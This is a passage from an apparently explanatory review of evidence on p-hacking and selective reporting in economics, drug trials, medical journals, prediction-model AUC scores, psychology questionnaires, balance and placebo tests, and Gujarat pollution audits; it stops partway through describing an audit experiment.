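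The authors also asked how his theory could explain the gap between instrumental variables and regression discontinuity, since neither involves an experiment. He suggested that regression discontinuity depends on a few choices with large consequences, such as the shape of the curve fitted on each side of the cutoff. But he put more weight on the fact that the methods lead economists to report different kinds of results. One regression-discontinuity article in the data, on elections and violence in Mexico, contributed eight estimates for the period before the election, when there should have been no effect. Results like these add to the low end of the histogram and make the method look less distorted.

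This leaves the low bunching in randomised trials hard to interpret. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* mentions a study by DellaVigna and Linos that compared trials in academic journals with larger trials by "nudge units", teams that test small changes to public services. The average reported effect was 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the nudge unit trials. Selection could produce such a gap without much bunching, although the two groups may also have tested different things.

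### A mix of real and absent effects

The estimate that 16% of insignificant instrumental-variable results are missing has another weakness. *Methods Matter* compared the observed histogram with a single smooth hump representing honest results, but Simonsohn showed that honest results can easily have two humps. If there is no real effect in half of all tests and the average z-statistic in the other half is 4, the histogram will have one hump near zero, another near 4 and a dip in between.

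He then built an example that looked like the published chart for difference-in-differences. In the example, no researcher had searched for or withheld results, but when he fitted a single-peaked curve, results seemed to be missing just below 1.96. He chose the numbers to produce this picture, so the real literature may not have the same mix of effects, but the example shows that the estimate of missing results depends heavily on the assumed curve. The same worry applies to the dip around 1.5 in the 2013 data.

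The projection test was designed for this situation, since its null hypothesis allows any mix of true effects. *When is p-hacking detectable?* applies it to the *Methods Matter* data. After removing results with missing numbers or very coarse rounding, 19,155 tests from 641 articles remained. (The 2013 paper also covered 641 articles, which is a coincidence.) Here are the p-values from the projection test and from the binomial test, which looks for too many p-values just under 0.05. A value below 0.05 counts as a detection:

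| Method | Binomial, printed numbers | Binomial, random digits added | Projection, printed numbers | Projection, random digits added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 0.01 | 0.89 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Instrumental variables | 0.50 | 0.78 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Difference-in-differences | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Regression discontinuity | 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

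With the numbers as printed, the binomial test detects a problem in every method except instrumental variables, the one that *Methods Matter* describes as the worst. Adding random digits to undo the rounding makes the detections disappear. The same happens with the six other tests in the comparison. The earlier paper on the power of these tests reported a similar result: "De-rounding drastically changes the results and empirical conclusions."

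The projection test detects a distortion in all four methods, and still does under two further ways of handling the rounding. In every case, the distance that chance can't explain is at least 14 times the limit on what rounding alone could cause. Neither rounding nor a mix of zero and non-zero effects can therefore explain this test's results.

This is good evidence that something distorted the results, and it extends further than *Methods Matter* did, to randomised trials and regression discontinuity. It is weaker evidence about which method is worst. The unexplained distance is about twice as large for instrumental variables as for the others, but it is a cautious lower limit that depends partly on the number of articles (263 for instrumental variables and 80 for regression discontinuity). Without the extra weight near 1.96, the test no longer detected distortion for two methods, difference-in-differences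 and regression discontinuity.

The projection test also can't measure how much selective reporting has exaggerated effects. The paper proves that no method based only on the distribution of t-statistics can put an upper limit on the exaggeration without assuming something about the form of the selection. For example, if true effects vary enough, researchers who always report the larger of two estimates will produce exactly the same distribution as honest researchers studying larger effects.

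### Authors, reviewers and editors

Authors, reviewers or editors could have caused the bunching in published articles. *Methods Matter* compared published articles with their earlier working-paper versions and found no meaningful difference. But this comparison covers only articles that a journal eventually accepted.

Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues also had access to rejected manuscripts. They sampled submissions from 2013 to 2018 to the *Journal of Human Resources*, an economics journal. It accepts about 6% of what it receives. The sample included 171 manuscripts that editors had rejected without review, 210 rejected after review, and the first and final drafts of 162 accepted ones.

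Results in the first submissions already bunched around the 10% and 5% thresholds, so the journal's own decisions can't have caused all of the bunching. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review had more bunching than those they sent to reviewers, partly because of differences between the authors. But among the reviewed manuscripts, the ones that reviewers recommended most strongly had the most bunching. Together, these decisions made little difference, since the final drafts of accepted papers had about the same distribution of results as the rejected submissions.

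Other journals later published about 60% of these rejected papers. The papers that never appeared had more bunching at the 5% level than the published ones, and less at 10%. If other journals had been screening out results that missed the 5% level, the unpublished papers should have had fewer results just past it.

This evidence has two gaps. Some manuscripts had probably been through other journals first, and their authors may have changed the main estimates to please earlier reviewers. Authors may also not have submitted the studies with the weakest results. The paper cites Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, who followed 221 planned survey experiments and found that researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones. Because this withholding happens before any editor sees the work, comparing submissions with published papers separates the effects of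 authors and journals but can't show whether authors searched for significant results or withheld weak ones.

Brodeur and colleagues anonymously surveyed economists in applied fields. About 30% said that in the previous five years they had stopped a study, or not submitted a paper, after finding null results. Around half had at least once reported only some of the outcomes or analyses they had run. About a quarter had chosen control variables after looking at the results, a similar share had changed a hypothesis to fit the findings, and 18% had excluded or recategorised data after seeing what difference it made. The survey doesn't measure how much each practice contributes to the bunching, and not all of these choices are dishonest. For example, a journal may not have room for every analysis.

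### Registering the analysis in advance

If most of the distortion is there before submission, it makes sense to try to limit what authors can do. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* therefore recommends pre-registration, which means publicly recording a study's plans before seeing the results, and pre-analysis plans, which set out the analyses the researchers will run.

*Methods Matter* named pre-registration as one reason to trust randomised trials, but the low bunching in trials doesn't isolate the effect of registration, because trials differ from other studies in too many other ways. For example, journals may be more willing to publish a null result from a trial. The projection test also found a distortion in trials.

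The more specific a registration is, the more it restricts researchers. Simonsohn looked up a well-known trial researcher in the registry that many economists use. The first entry he found listed eight "primary" outcomes, including income, health, food security and labour supply, and each could be measured in several ways. A researcher with a plan like this can still report whichever outcome looks best. Choosing among so many outcomes is also a fast way to search, so it may not leave any bunching for a later check to find. Simonsohn thinks registration makes p-hacking easier to identify but doesn't prevent it.

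### Commercial experiments

Stopping a test as soon as its result is significant should be especially tempting when the p-value is on a screen and updated daily. Many companies monitor p-values this way when they run A/B tests, experiments that show two versions of a web page to randomly chosen visitors. *A meta-analytic investigation of p-hacking in e-commerce experimentation*, a working paper from the Wharton School's Mack Institute, covers 2,482 such tests run by 245 online retailers between 2014 and 2017. The software's design encouraged early stopping, because when a p-value fell below 0.05, the result changed colour and moved from a "pending" list to an "actionable" one.

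The paper nevertheless finds no jump at 0.05. Its main test compares the number of final p-values just below the threshold with the number just above, after allowing for the slope of the distribution. The test's own p-value was at least 0.62 at all three band widths. Because companies might have reacted to whichever measure looked best, the paper also tested the smallest of the eight p-values each company could see, and the result was the same.

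The researchers had daily records of each experiment, so they could simulate early stopping. They picked some of the experiments at random, cut each one off on the first day its p-value was below 0.05, and ran their test on the altered data. If companies had intended to stop 30% of experiments this way, the test would have detected it about 95% of the time. The detection rate falls to 76% if they had intended to stop 20% of experiments, and to about 20% if they had intended to stop 10%. Detection is low at 10% partly because 70% of the experiments never had a p-value below 0.05 on any day, so they could not have been stopped this way. Widespread early stopping is therefore unlikely in these data, but the test could have missed a modest amount.

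One possible reason is that a company that acts on a false positive, for example by redesigning its checkout page, could lose sales, whereas an economist may never suffer for publishing one. The data also came directly from the testing platform, so nobody could withhold failures. However, the paper discusses earlier work by Berman and colleagues, which claimed that over 70% of experimenters in a different sample of more than 2,000 experiments stopped when the p-value fell below 0.10. The two studies differ in several ways, including the threshold they examined, and their disagreement is a reason not to generalise from either.

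### When samples are very large

Sometimes results pass a threshold so easily that researchers have no need to try different analyses to reach it. *Publication bias and p-hacking in the effect of COVID-19 on learning* reanalyses 291 estimates from 42 studies of how much pupils fell behind during the pandemic. The median sample is 50,000 pupils, and the largest is almost 11 million. At the median standard error, a loss of less than a twentieth of a school year is enough to be statistically significant. The typical z-statistic is about 11 in absolute value, so few of these researchers had any reason to worry about reaching the significance threshold of 1.96.

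The usual checks therefore provide little information. Nearly all the p-values are so close to zero that the p-curve is uninformative. The caliper test showed no robust excess, and according to the paper, the cluster near −1.96 in the raw histogram can also appear when many studies have similar sample sizes.

Researchers in this field could still have favoured large losses over small ones. Counts around 1.96 wouldn't show this, because it would have shifted estimates that were already far past the threshold, so the paper relies mainly on methods that use more than those counts. One averages over several models of publication bias. Another uses sample size to predict how precise each estimate should be, because sample size is harder to adjust after the fact than a standard error. Both methods gave an average loss of about 0.12 standard deviations, or 30% of a school year, compared with 0.14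 before correction. A method that models p-hacking directly gave a much smaller loss of 0.04, but it fitted part of the data poorly and the paper gives it less weight.

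## What have they found in medicine?

The trials that drug companies run to win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) show surprisingly little bunching, while results in medical journals show a great deal. A drug company has much more money at stake in a significant result than an economist does, because it must convince the FDA that a new drug works before selling it in the United States. If bunching depended only on the money at stake, these trials should have a lot of it.

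### Drug trials in a public registry

Companies test a drug in stages. Phase II trials examine safety and give early evidence of whether the drug works, typically in a small group of patients. Phase III trials are larger, and the FDA relies mainly on them when deciding whether to approve the drug. US law requires the sponsors of many such trials (companies, universities or public agencies) to register them on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, and post the results there even if no journal publishes them.

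In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) analysed the p-values on ClinicalTrials.gov as of August 2019. They focused on primary outcomes, the measures that decide whether a trial counts as a success, and converted each p-value to a z-statistic. Their histograms cover 3,953 results from phase II and 3,664 from phase III. They left out one sponsor, Colgate-Palmolive, which had reported a p-value of exactly 0.05 for 137 of its 150 results. The company presumably meant "0.05 or less", but these results alone would have created a large spike at a z-statistic of 1.96.

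Without Colgate-Palmolive, none of the histograms has a spike just above 1.96, so sponsors don't seem to have pushed near misses over the threshold. In a density-discontinuity test, only phase III trials by smaller companies (those outside the ten with the largest revenues) showed a significant jump at 1.96. The phase III curve for the ten largest also jumps there, but chance could explain the increase. For the smaller companies, the curve stays high well past the threshold instead of falling back after a narrow peak. This fits selective reporting better than pushing near misses over the threshold, which adds results mainly just above it.

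Adda and colleagues also compared the share of significant results in the two phases:

| Sponsor | Significant in phase II | Significant in phase III |
|---|---|---|
| Universities, public agencies and others | 34.7% | 34.8% |
| Companies | 45.7% | 70.6% |

Trials also report secondary outcomes, which matter less for approval. These showed no meaningful jump at 1.96 for any group of sponsors in either phase, and the rise between phases in company trials was much smaller than for primary outcomes. General carelessness should affect both kinds of outcome, so the difference suggests that the incentives contributed to the irregularities.

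### Dropping weak drugs between phases

Companies don't take every drug into phase III, which could explain at least some of the suspicious-looking rise from 45.7% to 70.6%. A company often gives up on a drug after a disappointing phase II result, which saves money and spares patients a trial of a drug that probably doesn't work. Adda and colleagues call this selective continuation. Suppose 45 of 100 drugs have significant phase II results, and companies continue with 40% of those and 20% of the rest. Then 18 drugs with significant results and 11 without go on to phase III. Among these drugs, 62% of the phase II results were significant, although nobody has hidden or altered anything.

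To measure how much of the real increase came about this way, the researchers read the phase II protocols and identified the main drug or drug combination in 1,773 trials. They then searched the registry for a phase III trial that started later and tested the same drugs for the same condition. They counted a phase III trial even if its sponsor had posted no results, so a company that hid a failed trial would still count as having continued.

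For company trials, they then estimated how the probability $P$ of continuing depends on the phase II z-statistic:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta z + \text{controls}.$$

The controls include trial size, medical condition and whether the comparison was with a placebo. The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.40 for the ten largest companies and 0.27 for the others, so an extra unit of $z$ multiplies the odds of continuing by about 1.5 at a large company and 1.3 at a smaller one. Large companies continued after 25% of phase II results, compared with 34% for smaller companies. Adda and colleagues suggest that large companies give up weak drugs more readily because they have many other projects to spend money on.

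Finally, they weighted each phase II result by its estimated probability of continuing. The weighted results show what phase III would look like if dropping weak drugs were the only thing that changed between phases. In percentage points, the comparison came out as follows:

| | Ten largest companies | Smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the share of significant results | 21.9 | 25.8 |
| Explained by selective continuation | 18.5 | 7.4 |
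| Unexplained | 3.4 | 18.4 |

The remaining 3.4 points at the large companies could be due to chance. The difference between large and smaller companies also doesn't depend much on how "large" is defined. Under 56 definitions, selective continuation explained between 57% and 101% of the rise at large companies and between 19% and 44% at smaller ones.

This calculation assumes that a drug's expected z-statistic is the same in phase III as in a similar phase II trial, which could be wrong in either direction. Phase III trials are larger, and for a drug that works, four times as many patients will roughly double the average z-statistic. But some drugs reach phase III because of lucky phase II results, and that luck won't carry over. If smaller companies increase the size of their trials more between phases, trial size rather than misreporting explains part of their 18.4 points. Larger trials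 can't explain the jump at 1.96 in the same group of trials, however, so some smaller companies probably withheld or altered results, though the 18.4 points are a poor guide to how many did. Adda and colleagues think that smaller companies may have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose.

Selective continuation is strategic in the same way as the stopping in Henry and Ottaviani's model of drug approval. It strongly affects which results appear in phase III, but it causes no bunching there. Even if a company continued only when its phase II z-statistic was above 1.96, its phase III z-statistic would come from a new trial with its own random noise, which would smooth out the sharp cutoff.

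### Registering before the trial starts

The law gives sponsors until 21 days after a trial starts to register it, but many register much later. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, compared 3,604 trials registered by their start date with 1,206 registered later. For primary outcomes, the density of z-scores in the late group is about 54% higher just above 1.96 than just below it, while in the other group it is almost smooth. The jump comes mainly from the trials with the longest delays, whose sponsors had the most opportunity to adjust their plans. Secondary outcomes show no jump in either group.

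Sponsors who register on time also tend to run their trials more carefully. For example, 57.5% of trials registered on time had a data monitoring committee, compared with 46.4% of late ones. The difference in bunching remained when Decker and Ottaviani allowed for such features and for differences between sponsors. But sponsors choose when to register each trial, so this doesn't prove that registering on time reduces bunching. The registry also doesn't require a full analysis plan, which may matter. Decker and Ottaviani cite a study of randomised trials in economics journals in which registration alone made no difference to signs of p-hacking, but trials with a complete analysis plan showed fewer.

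The larger gap in this evidence is the results that sponsors never posted. Only 43.5% of the trials Decker and Ottaviani considered had any results in the registry, and only 9.5% had an exact p-value for a primary outcome. The law allows fines of over $10,000 a day, but by April 2023 the FDA had issued four notices of non-compliance and collected no fines. The trials with exact p-values are larger than the rest and more often have safeguards such as blinding, so Decker and Ottaviani expect p-hacking to be worse in the trials they couldn't check.

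### Confidence intervals in medical journals

Results published in journals look very different. *Examination of CIs in health and medical journals from 1976 to 2019* (Barnett and Wren, 2019) examines confidence intervals instead of p-values. Medical papers often report a ratio, such as the risk of a heart attack with a drug divided by the risk without it, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. The result is significant at the 5% level if the interval excludes 1, as an interval from 1.02 to 1.60 does but one from 0.98 to 1.54 does not. An author who wants a significant result needs a lower limit above 1 or an upper limit below 1.

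Barnett and Wren used software to collect over 968,000 intervals from abstracts and over 350,000 from full papers. For every value, they plotted the share of limits that fell below it, which should give a smooth S-shaped curve. Instead, the curve rises abruptly just above 1 for lower limits and just below 1 for upper limits. The rise looks somewhat sharper in abstracts than in full papers, and the pattern has persisted for decades.

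For comparison, they plotted more than 100,000 intervals from a project that used insurance claims to compare 17 depression treatments on 22 outcomes. The project reported every result, and its curves pass smoothly through 1. This shows that calculating ratios and intervals doesn't by itself create a step at 1, though one project on depression isn't enough to establish what the distribution for all of medicine should look like.

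Barnett and Wren relied on charts and didn't estimate the size of the excess, but they avoided one problem with collecting p-values by computer by using confidence intervals instead. *Significance bias*, a study of 12,440 abstracts on oral health, found that 25% of the p-values were exactly 0.05. Most of these probably come from authors who reported the threshold instead of the p-value, as Colgate-Palmolive seems to have done. Authors have no similar shorthand for a confidence interval, so the pile-up around 1 is harder to dismiss.

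### Why the trial data look cleaner

The Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews is another source of medical results, and its reviewers try to include unpublished studies on each question. *When is p-hacking detectable?* applies its projection test to 17,680 outcomes from 5,310 randomised trials in the database, each with at least 100 participants. The test found no distortion, with a p-value of 0.99 under all four ways of handling rounding, and neither did the seven other tests. A lack of data is unlikely to explain this, since the projection test detected distortions in economics with far fewer articles.

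Adda and colleagues suggest that the contrast with journals may arise partly because editors and reviewers can reject insignificant results, whereas a registry includes whatever sponsors post. This may explain little of the contrast, because in economics the results already bunched in manuscripts that the journal's editors had not yet seen.

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, so researchers have less need to adjust for differences between patients. Researchers who compare treatments using existing medical records must choose which patients to include and what to adjust for, and each choice gives them an opportunity to search for a significant result. *Analysis of indications for selectively missing results in comparative registry-based studies* examined such studies based on patient registries. Of the 13 z-statistics between 1.76 and 2.16, 11 were above 1.96. A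 caliper test gives a p-value of 0.011, though 13 results are too few to estimate the size of the problem precisely.

The Cochrane analysis recalculated test statistics from the average and spread of the outcome in each group of patients, instead of using the reported ones. This would undo any significance that researchers had reached by adding control variables or switching to another statistical test, but not the effects of excluding certain patients or leaving an outcome out of the report. The sample also wasn't limited to primary outcomes, which are where the ClinicalTrials.gov data showed irregularities. The null result is therefore good evidence that the basic comparisons in large trials don't bunch, but weaker evidence about how researchers analysed the outcomes they cared about most. Some kinds of selection can also leave the curve smooth and so go undetected.

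None of these studies follows the same trials from the registry into the journals. Doing so would help separate the effect of publication from differences between the studies.

### Performance scores for prediction models

For p-values, theory limits the shapes that honest results can take. Many other scores have no such theory, including one that medical researchers use to judge prediction models. A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's risk of some outcome, such as death after admission to intensive care. Its usual performance score is the AUC, which stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve" but has a simpler meaning. Pick one patient at random from those who died and one from those who survived. The AUC is the probability that the model gave the higher risk $r$ to the patient who died:

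$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(r_{\text{died}} > r_{\text{survived}}).$$

Suppose a model gave risks of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3 to three patients who died, and 0.5 and 0.1 to two who survived. It puts five of the six possible pairs in the right order, so its AUC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect model would get 1.

Authors often attach labels to ranges of AUC. In one scheme, 0.7 to 0.8 is acceptable, 0.8 to 0.9 is excellent and anything higher is outstanding. In another, the same ranges are fair, good and excellent. In *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, White, Parsons and colleagues (2023) found no clear origin or scientific basis for these cutoffs, but suspected that researchers aim for them anyway.

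A researcher with an AUC of 0.79 has many ways to reach 0.81. She can try hundreds of combinations of predictors, remove patients whose outcomes are hard to predict, or measure performance on the data she used to build the model. Researchers often split their data at random, build the model on one part and test it on the other, so she can also get a new AUC by splitting the data again.

White and colleagues searched over 19 million abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, and extracted 306,888 AUC values from 96,986 of them. About 30% of the values were the ends of confidence intervals, which they analysed separately. They sorted the rest into bins 0.01 wide, leaving out values with a single decimal place, such as 0.8, because rounding would have created spikes at the cutoffs they wanted to examine. They then fitted a spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomial pieces, that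 was flexible enough to follow a broad hump but too stiff to follow a narrow bump.

The observed counts rise well above this curve just past 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and fall below it just before those cutoffs. The differences add up to thousands of results and remain when the analysis uses only the highest AUC in each abstract. White and colleagues fitted the curve to all the bins, including those near the cutoffs, so the surplus will have pulled the curve up a little, and they may have underestimated the surplus.

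The software could have caused the pattern by misreading abstracts. A sentence that describes any AUC above 0.8 as good contains a number that isn't a result. White and colleagues therefore compared the software's work with their own reading:

- In 300 abstracts indexed under "area under curve", the software was right about 98% of those that contained an AUC and 93% of those that didn't. Many of the mistakes involved studies of drug doses, which use the same phrase for something else.
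- In a random sample of 100 abstracts in which the software had found an AUC, 99 really had one. In another 100 where it had found none, it was right every time.
- When they examined particular values, they found that readings of exactly 1 were too unreliable to keep. Readings of exactly 0.7 and 0.8 had more errors than readings of 0.81, because authors sometimes mention the cutoffs in passing.

Removing the false readings at 0.7 and 0.8 would strengthen the finding. The bins count a value of exactly 0.80 as below the cutoff, so without those readings there would be even fewer values below it and the step would be larger.

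To see whether editors were responsible, White and colleagues looked separately at *PLOS ONE*, a journal that welcomes negative results and doesn't select papers for novelty or impact. Its AUC values show a similar pattern, with many more just above 0.8 than just below. This suggests that authors produced the pattern, although they may have done so by not submitting their weaker models.

Authors also choose what goes into an abstract. If they mention an AUC of 0.81 but leave one of 0.79 for the main text, the AUCs in abstracts will show a step at 0.8 even though nobody ran an extra analysis. White and colleagues reply that the best AUC in a paper is probably in its abstract too, and that earlier work found similar p-hacking in abstracts and full texts. These points are reasonable, but they don't cover authors who leave a disappointing AUC out of the abstract.

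The biggest limitation is that nobody knows how AUC values would be distributed if no one had searched. White and colleagues expect a fairly smooth distribution with no inflexion points, where a curve changes the direction of its bend. That is too strict, since even an ordinary bell curve has two. Some diseases are much easier to predict than others, and mixing them could give a lumpy curve. But to explain the bunching, the lumps would have to start abruptly at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and there is no medical reason for them to start there. The evidence that AUC values bunch is therefore strong, but any estimate of how many are out of place depends on the spline.

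The lower ends of the confidence intervals also show a shortage at 0.55 and a surplus at 0.57. White and colleagues checked several hundred of these abstracts by hand and found few errors. They suggest that some researchers wanted the lower limit to be clearly above 0.5, the score for guessing. However, they proposed this after seeing the data, and neither number is a cutoff in the labelling schemes they quote, so this pattern is weaker evidence of searching than the surpluses at the three cutoffs they had named in advance.

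### The reliability of questionnaires

Psychologists have found similar bunching in Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely the answers to a questionnaire's questions are related. Many researchers treat 0.70 as the minimum. In *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70*, Hussey, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) gathered more than 30,000 values from American Psychological Association journals, more than 89,000 from work psychology journals and more than 67,000 from a database of psychological tests. They looked for excesses at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and report robust evidence of one at 0.70. They conclude that justifiable measurement practices can't explain it.

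A researcher whose questionnaire has an alpha of 0.68 can often raise it to 0.70 by dropping the question whose answers correlate least with the rest. This can be a sensible way to improve a questionnaire while designing it. But if the researcher chooses the question using the same answers that go into the reported alpha, some of the improvement is luck, and alpha may fall again when a new group fills in the questionnaire.

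## What happens when the tester wants a low or null result?

Researchers sometimes want a null result. Before claiming that a treatment worked, they often test for differences that shouldn't exist, and a significant result on one of these tests casts doubt on the whole study. Factories and AI developers may also hope for a low reading. In these cases, strategic testing should leave too few results on the unfavourable side of the threshold. It is harder to predict what happens to the missing results. Most seem never to appear in journals, whereas pollution auditors in one Indian state reported them as just under the legal limit.

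### Balance tests in animal experiments

Suppose a biologist gives extra testosterone to half of a group of male animals and records how well each one attracts mates. Larger males may attract more mates anyway, so a difference in body size between the two groups could distort the result. A balance test checks for such a difference. If chance alone decided which animals got the testosterone, 5% of balance tests should be significant at the 5% level.

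The p-values as a whole should spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the analyst doesn't have to allow for an unknown mix of true effects, as they would with main results. Mistakes in assigning the animals would only add small p-values, so a shortage of them is hard to explain innocently.

Chuard, Vrtílek and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that nonsignificant results are sometimes preferred*, looked for this shortage of significant results in three leading behavioural ecology journals. Of the 1,805 articles they checked, 250 had usable results, with 510 balance tests between them. Only four articles reported a significant difference. At a rate of 5%, 12 or 13 would be expected, and a count of four or fewer would occur by chance about 0.5% of the time. The 5% rate also understates the expected number, because an article was counted as significant if any of its tests was, and an article with several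 tests has more than a 5% chance of that.

An author who finds a significant difference they didn't want can leave the test out, which is selective reporting, or change the data or the analysis until the difference is no longer significant, which is reverse p-hacking. For example, they might remove a few unusually large males from one group. Chuard and colleagues expected reverse p-hacking to leave a pile-up just above 0.05, since an author who removes one animal at a time would stop as soon as the p-value crossed the threshold. They found no pile-up, with fewer p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 than between 0.10 and 0.15.

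This points towards selective reporting but doesn't rule out reverse p-hacking. Chuard and colleagues concede that many forms of reverse p-hacking would push a p-value well past 0.10. The printed p-values are also incomplete, because authors often wrote "all NS" (not significant) instead of exact numbers. They may be especially reluctant to print a p-value of 0.07, which many readers would see as nearly significant.

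Chuard and colleagues think selective reporting is the simplest explanation, partly because leaving out a test takes the least work. They estimate that up to 371 other articles had the data for a balance test but didn't report one, although they call this count subjective. Nobody knows how many of those researchers ran the test and left it out because of the result.

Too few significant differences can also have a harmless cause. A biologist can rank the animals by size and divide them evenly between the groups, so that far fewer than 5% of such experiments show a significant size difference. Chuard and colleagues meant to include only experiments with random assignment, but they could have included some of these by mistake if the articles described their methods loosely.

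### Placebo tests in economics

A placebo test repeats a study's main analysis in a setting where there should be no effect. An economist who thinks a 2010 tax cut raised employment might pretend the cut came in 2005 and run the same analysis on data from before 2010. If the imaginary cut also seems to raise employment, something is probably wrong with the method.

Dreber, Johannesson and Yang (2023), in *Selective Reporting of Placebo Tests in Top Economics Journals*, collected placebo tests from 377 papers published in 11 journals between 2009 and 2021. They included a test only if its authors expected no effect and treated a null result as support for their method. They ran a pilot study on a twelfth journal, then registered their analysis plan before collecting the main data.

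In the average paper, 3.10% of placebo tests were significant at the 5% level, where 5% would be expected. The shortage was clearest for significant effects in the same direction as the main result, which do the most damage to a paper's argument. These made up 1.29% of tests instead of the expected 2.5%. Significant effects in the opposite direction made up 1.82%, a shortfall that chance could explain. Chance could also explain the difference between 1.29% and 1.82%, so it is unclear whether authors treat the two directions differently.

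These figures may understate the problem. Some of the methods must have had real flaws, which should have pushed the share of placebo tests with significant results above 5%. (Overly large standard errors, however, would make significant results rarer even if nobody hid any.) Yet in 372 of the 376 papers that Dreber and colleagues could classify, the authors concluded that the placebo tests supported their method. In the other four, they expressed some concern but still stood by their findings.

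Counting significant results won't reveal every way of passing a placebo test. An economist could choose a test that is unlikely to find anything, for example by running it on a small sample. Even if the method had a serious flaw, the test would come out significant only slightly more than 5% of the time. A journal full of such weak tests would therefore show no sign of strategic testing by this measure.

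### Estimating how many tests are missing

In *Examining Selection Pressures in the Publication Process*, Snyder and Zhuo tried to estimate what share of unwelcome results had disappeared. They collected 29,776 balance, placebo and similar tests from 893 articles in 59 economics journals. They call these "sniff tests" because a significant result smells bad but there is no formal standard for passing.

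Their main estimate uses balance tests from randomised trials. Randomisation rarely fails, so the p-values should be spread almost evenly. However, economists running a trial sometimes draw the groups again if the first draw looks lopsided, or match similar participants before assigning them. Both are legitimate, and both make the groups more alike than a single random draw would. Snyder and Zhuo therefore kept only trials in which this was unlikely, for instance because a public lottery had decided who got the treatment. That left 2,953 tests. Without selection, each row of this table should be close to 5%:

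| p-value | Share of balance tests |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.05 | 4.6% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 2.5% |
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 3.3% |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 5.4% |

About 10.4% of the tests have p-values below 0.15, instead of 15%. How many results this implies are missing depends on what happened to them. Take 1,000 published tests, with 104 below 0.15 and 896 above:

- If authors changed their analyses to move p-values above 0.15, there were 1,000 tests to begin with and 150 of them were below 0.15. Authors moved 46 of those, or 31%.
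- If authors or journals dropped the tests altogether, the 896 tests above 0.15 are 85% of the original number, which must have been about 1,054. Of these, 158 were below 0.15, and 54 of them, or 34%, have disappeared.

Write $r$ for the upper end of the range (0.15) and $\pi$ for the share of published tests below it. The removal rate then lies between

$$\frac{r-\pi}{r} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{r-\pi}{r(1-\pi)}.$$

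Snyder and Zhuo's own figures are 30.8%, which holds even if some randomisations failed, and 34.4%, which assumes that none did.

That narrow range covers only the uncertainty about what happened to the missing tests. Sampling error adds roughly 16 percentage points in either direction, because the tests come from just 85 articles. The estimate also depends on the method. *Sniff Tests as a Screen in the Publication Process* (Snyder and Zhuo, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, fitted a more specific model and estimated that 46% of significant balance tests had gone missing. The later estimate of about a third needs fewer assumptions.

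Most of the shortage lies, somewhat surprisingly, between 0.05 and 0.15, while the share below 0.05 is nearly normal. A difference with a p-value of 0.07 still gets a star in tables that mark the 10% level, so authors may want to avoid it too. A few trials with faulty randomisation could also have added very small p-values and hidden part of the shortage below 0.05.

By contrast, 9.1% of p-values in the collection's other tests are below 0.05, almost twice the expected share. These tests include placebo tests and balance tests outside randomised trials. The result appears to conflict with that of Dreber and colleagues because they counted only placebo tests whose authors expected no effect, whereas Snyder and Zhuo included a much wider mix. If unwelcome results disappeared at the same rate as in the randomised trials, at least 40% of the tests with p-values below 0.15 reflected a real problem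 with the method rather than bad luck. Authors nevertheless said confidently that the test had passed, or that the result was due to chance, in about half of these cases.

### Why the missing results don't pile up

Neither of the two studies that examined exact p-values found a surplus just above 0.05. In Snyder and Zhuo's balance tests, the surplus is above 0.85, far from any threshold.

One likely reason is that a balance test is easy to leave out. A paper must report its main result, but few readers will notice if a table compares the groups by age and education but omits income.

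Even an author who replaces an unwelcome test may not create a pile-up. Suppose the groups differ significantly in income, so the author reports household size instead. If income and household size are unrelated, the new p-value could fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If every author kept switching until the difference was insignificant, the 5% of results expected below 0.05 would spread evenly over the rest of the range. Each band 0.05 wide would then hold about 5.3% of the results instead of 5%, a difference that is almost impossible to see in a histogram. Deleting every significant test would produce the same published distribution.

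Only small adjustments, such as removing one animal at a time, should leave results just above 0.05. This is Simonsohn's distinction between slow and fast p-hacking again, except that here the tester wants a p-value above the threshold. The published p-values can therefore show that unwelcome results are missing, but not whether authors reran their tests or withheld the results. None of the three research teams claims to be able to tell which happened. Finding out would require a record of every test the authors ran, or someone to repeat the measurements.

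### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers repeated auditors' pollution measurements. The state's High Court had ordered industrial plants with high pollution potential in 1996 to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant in the programme's second-most-polluting category chose and paid a private audit firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The firm sent its report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

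Under this arrangement, a plant could look for an auditor who would give it good readings, and an auditor known for being lenient could expect more business. The regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, but it barely used the reports because it didn't trust them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost an auditor around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably writing down readings without taking all the measurements.

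An auditor who invents a reading can choose any value, unlike an economist who keeps trying analyses. A reading just under the limit lets the client pass and may attract less attention than a very low one.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment to change these incentives. It covered all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers randomly placed 233 of the plants under new rules for 2009 and 2010, while the rest stayed under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

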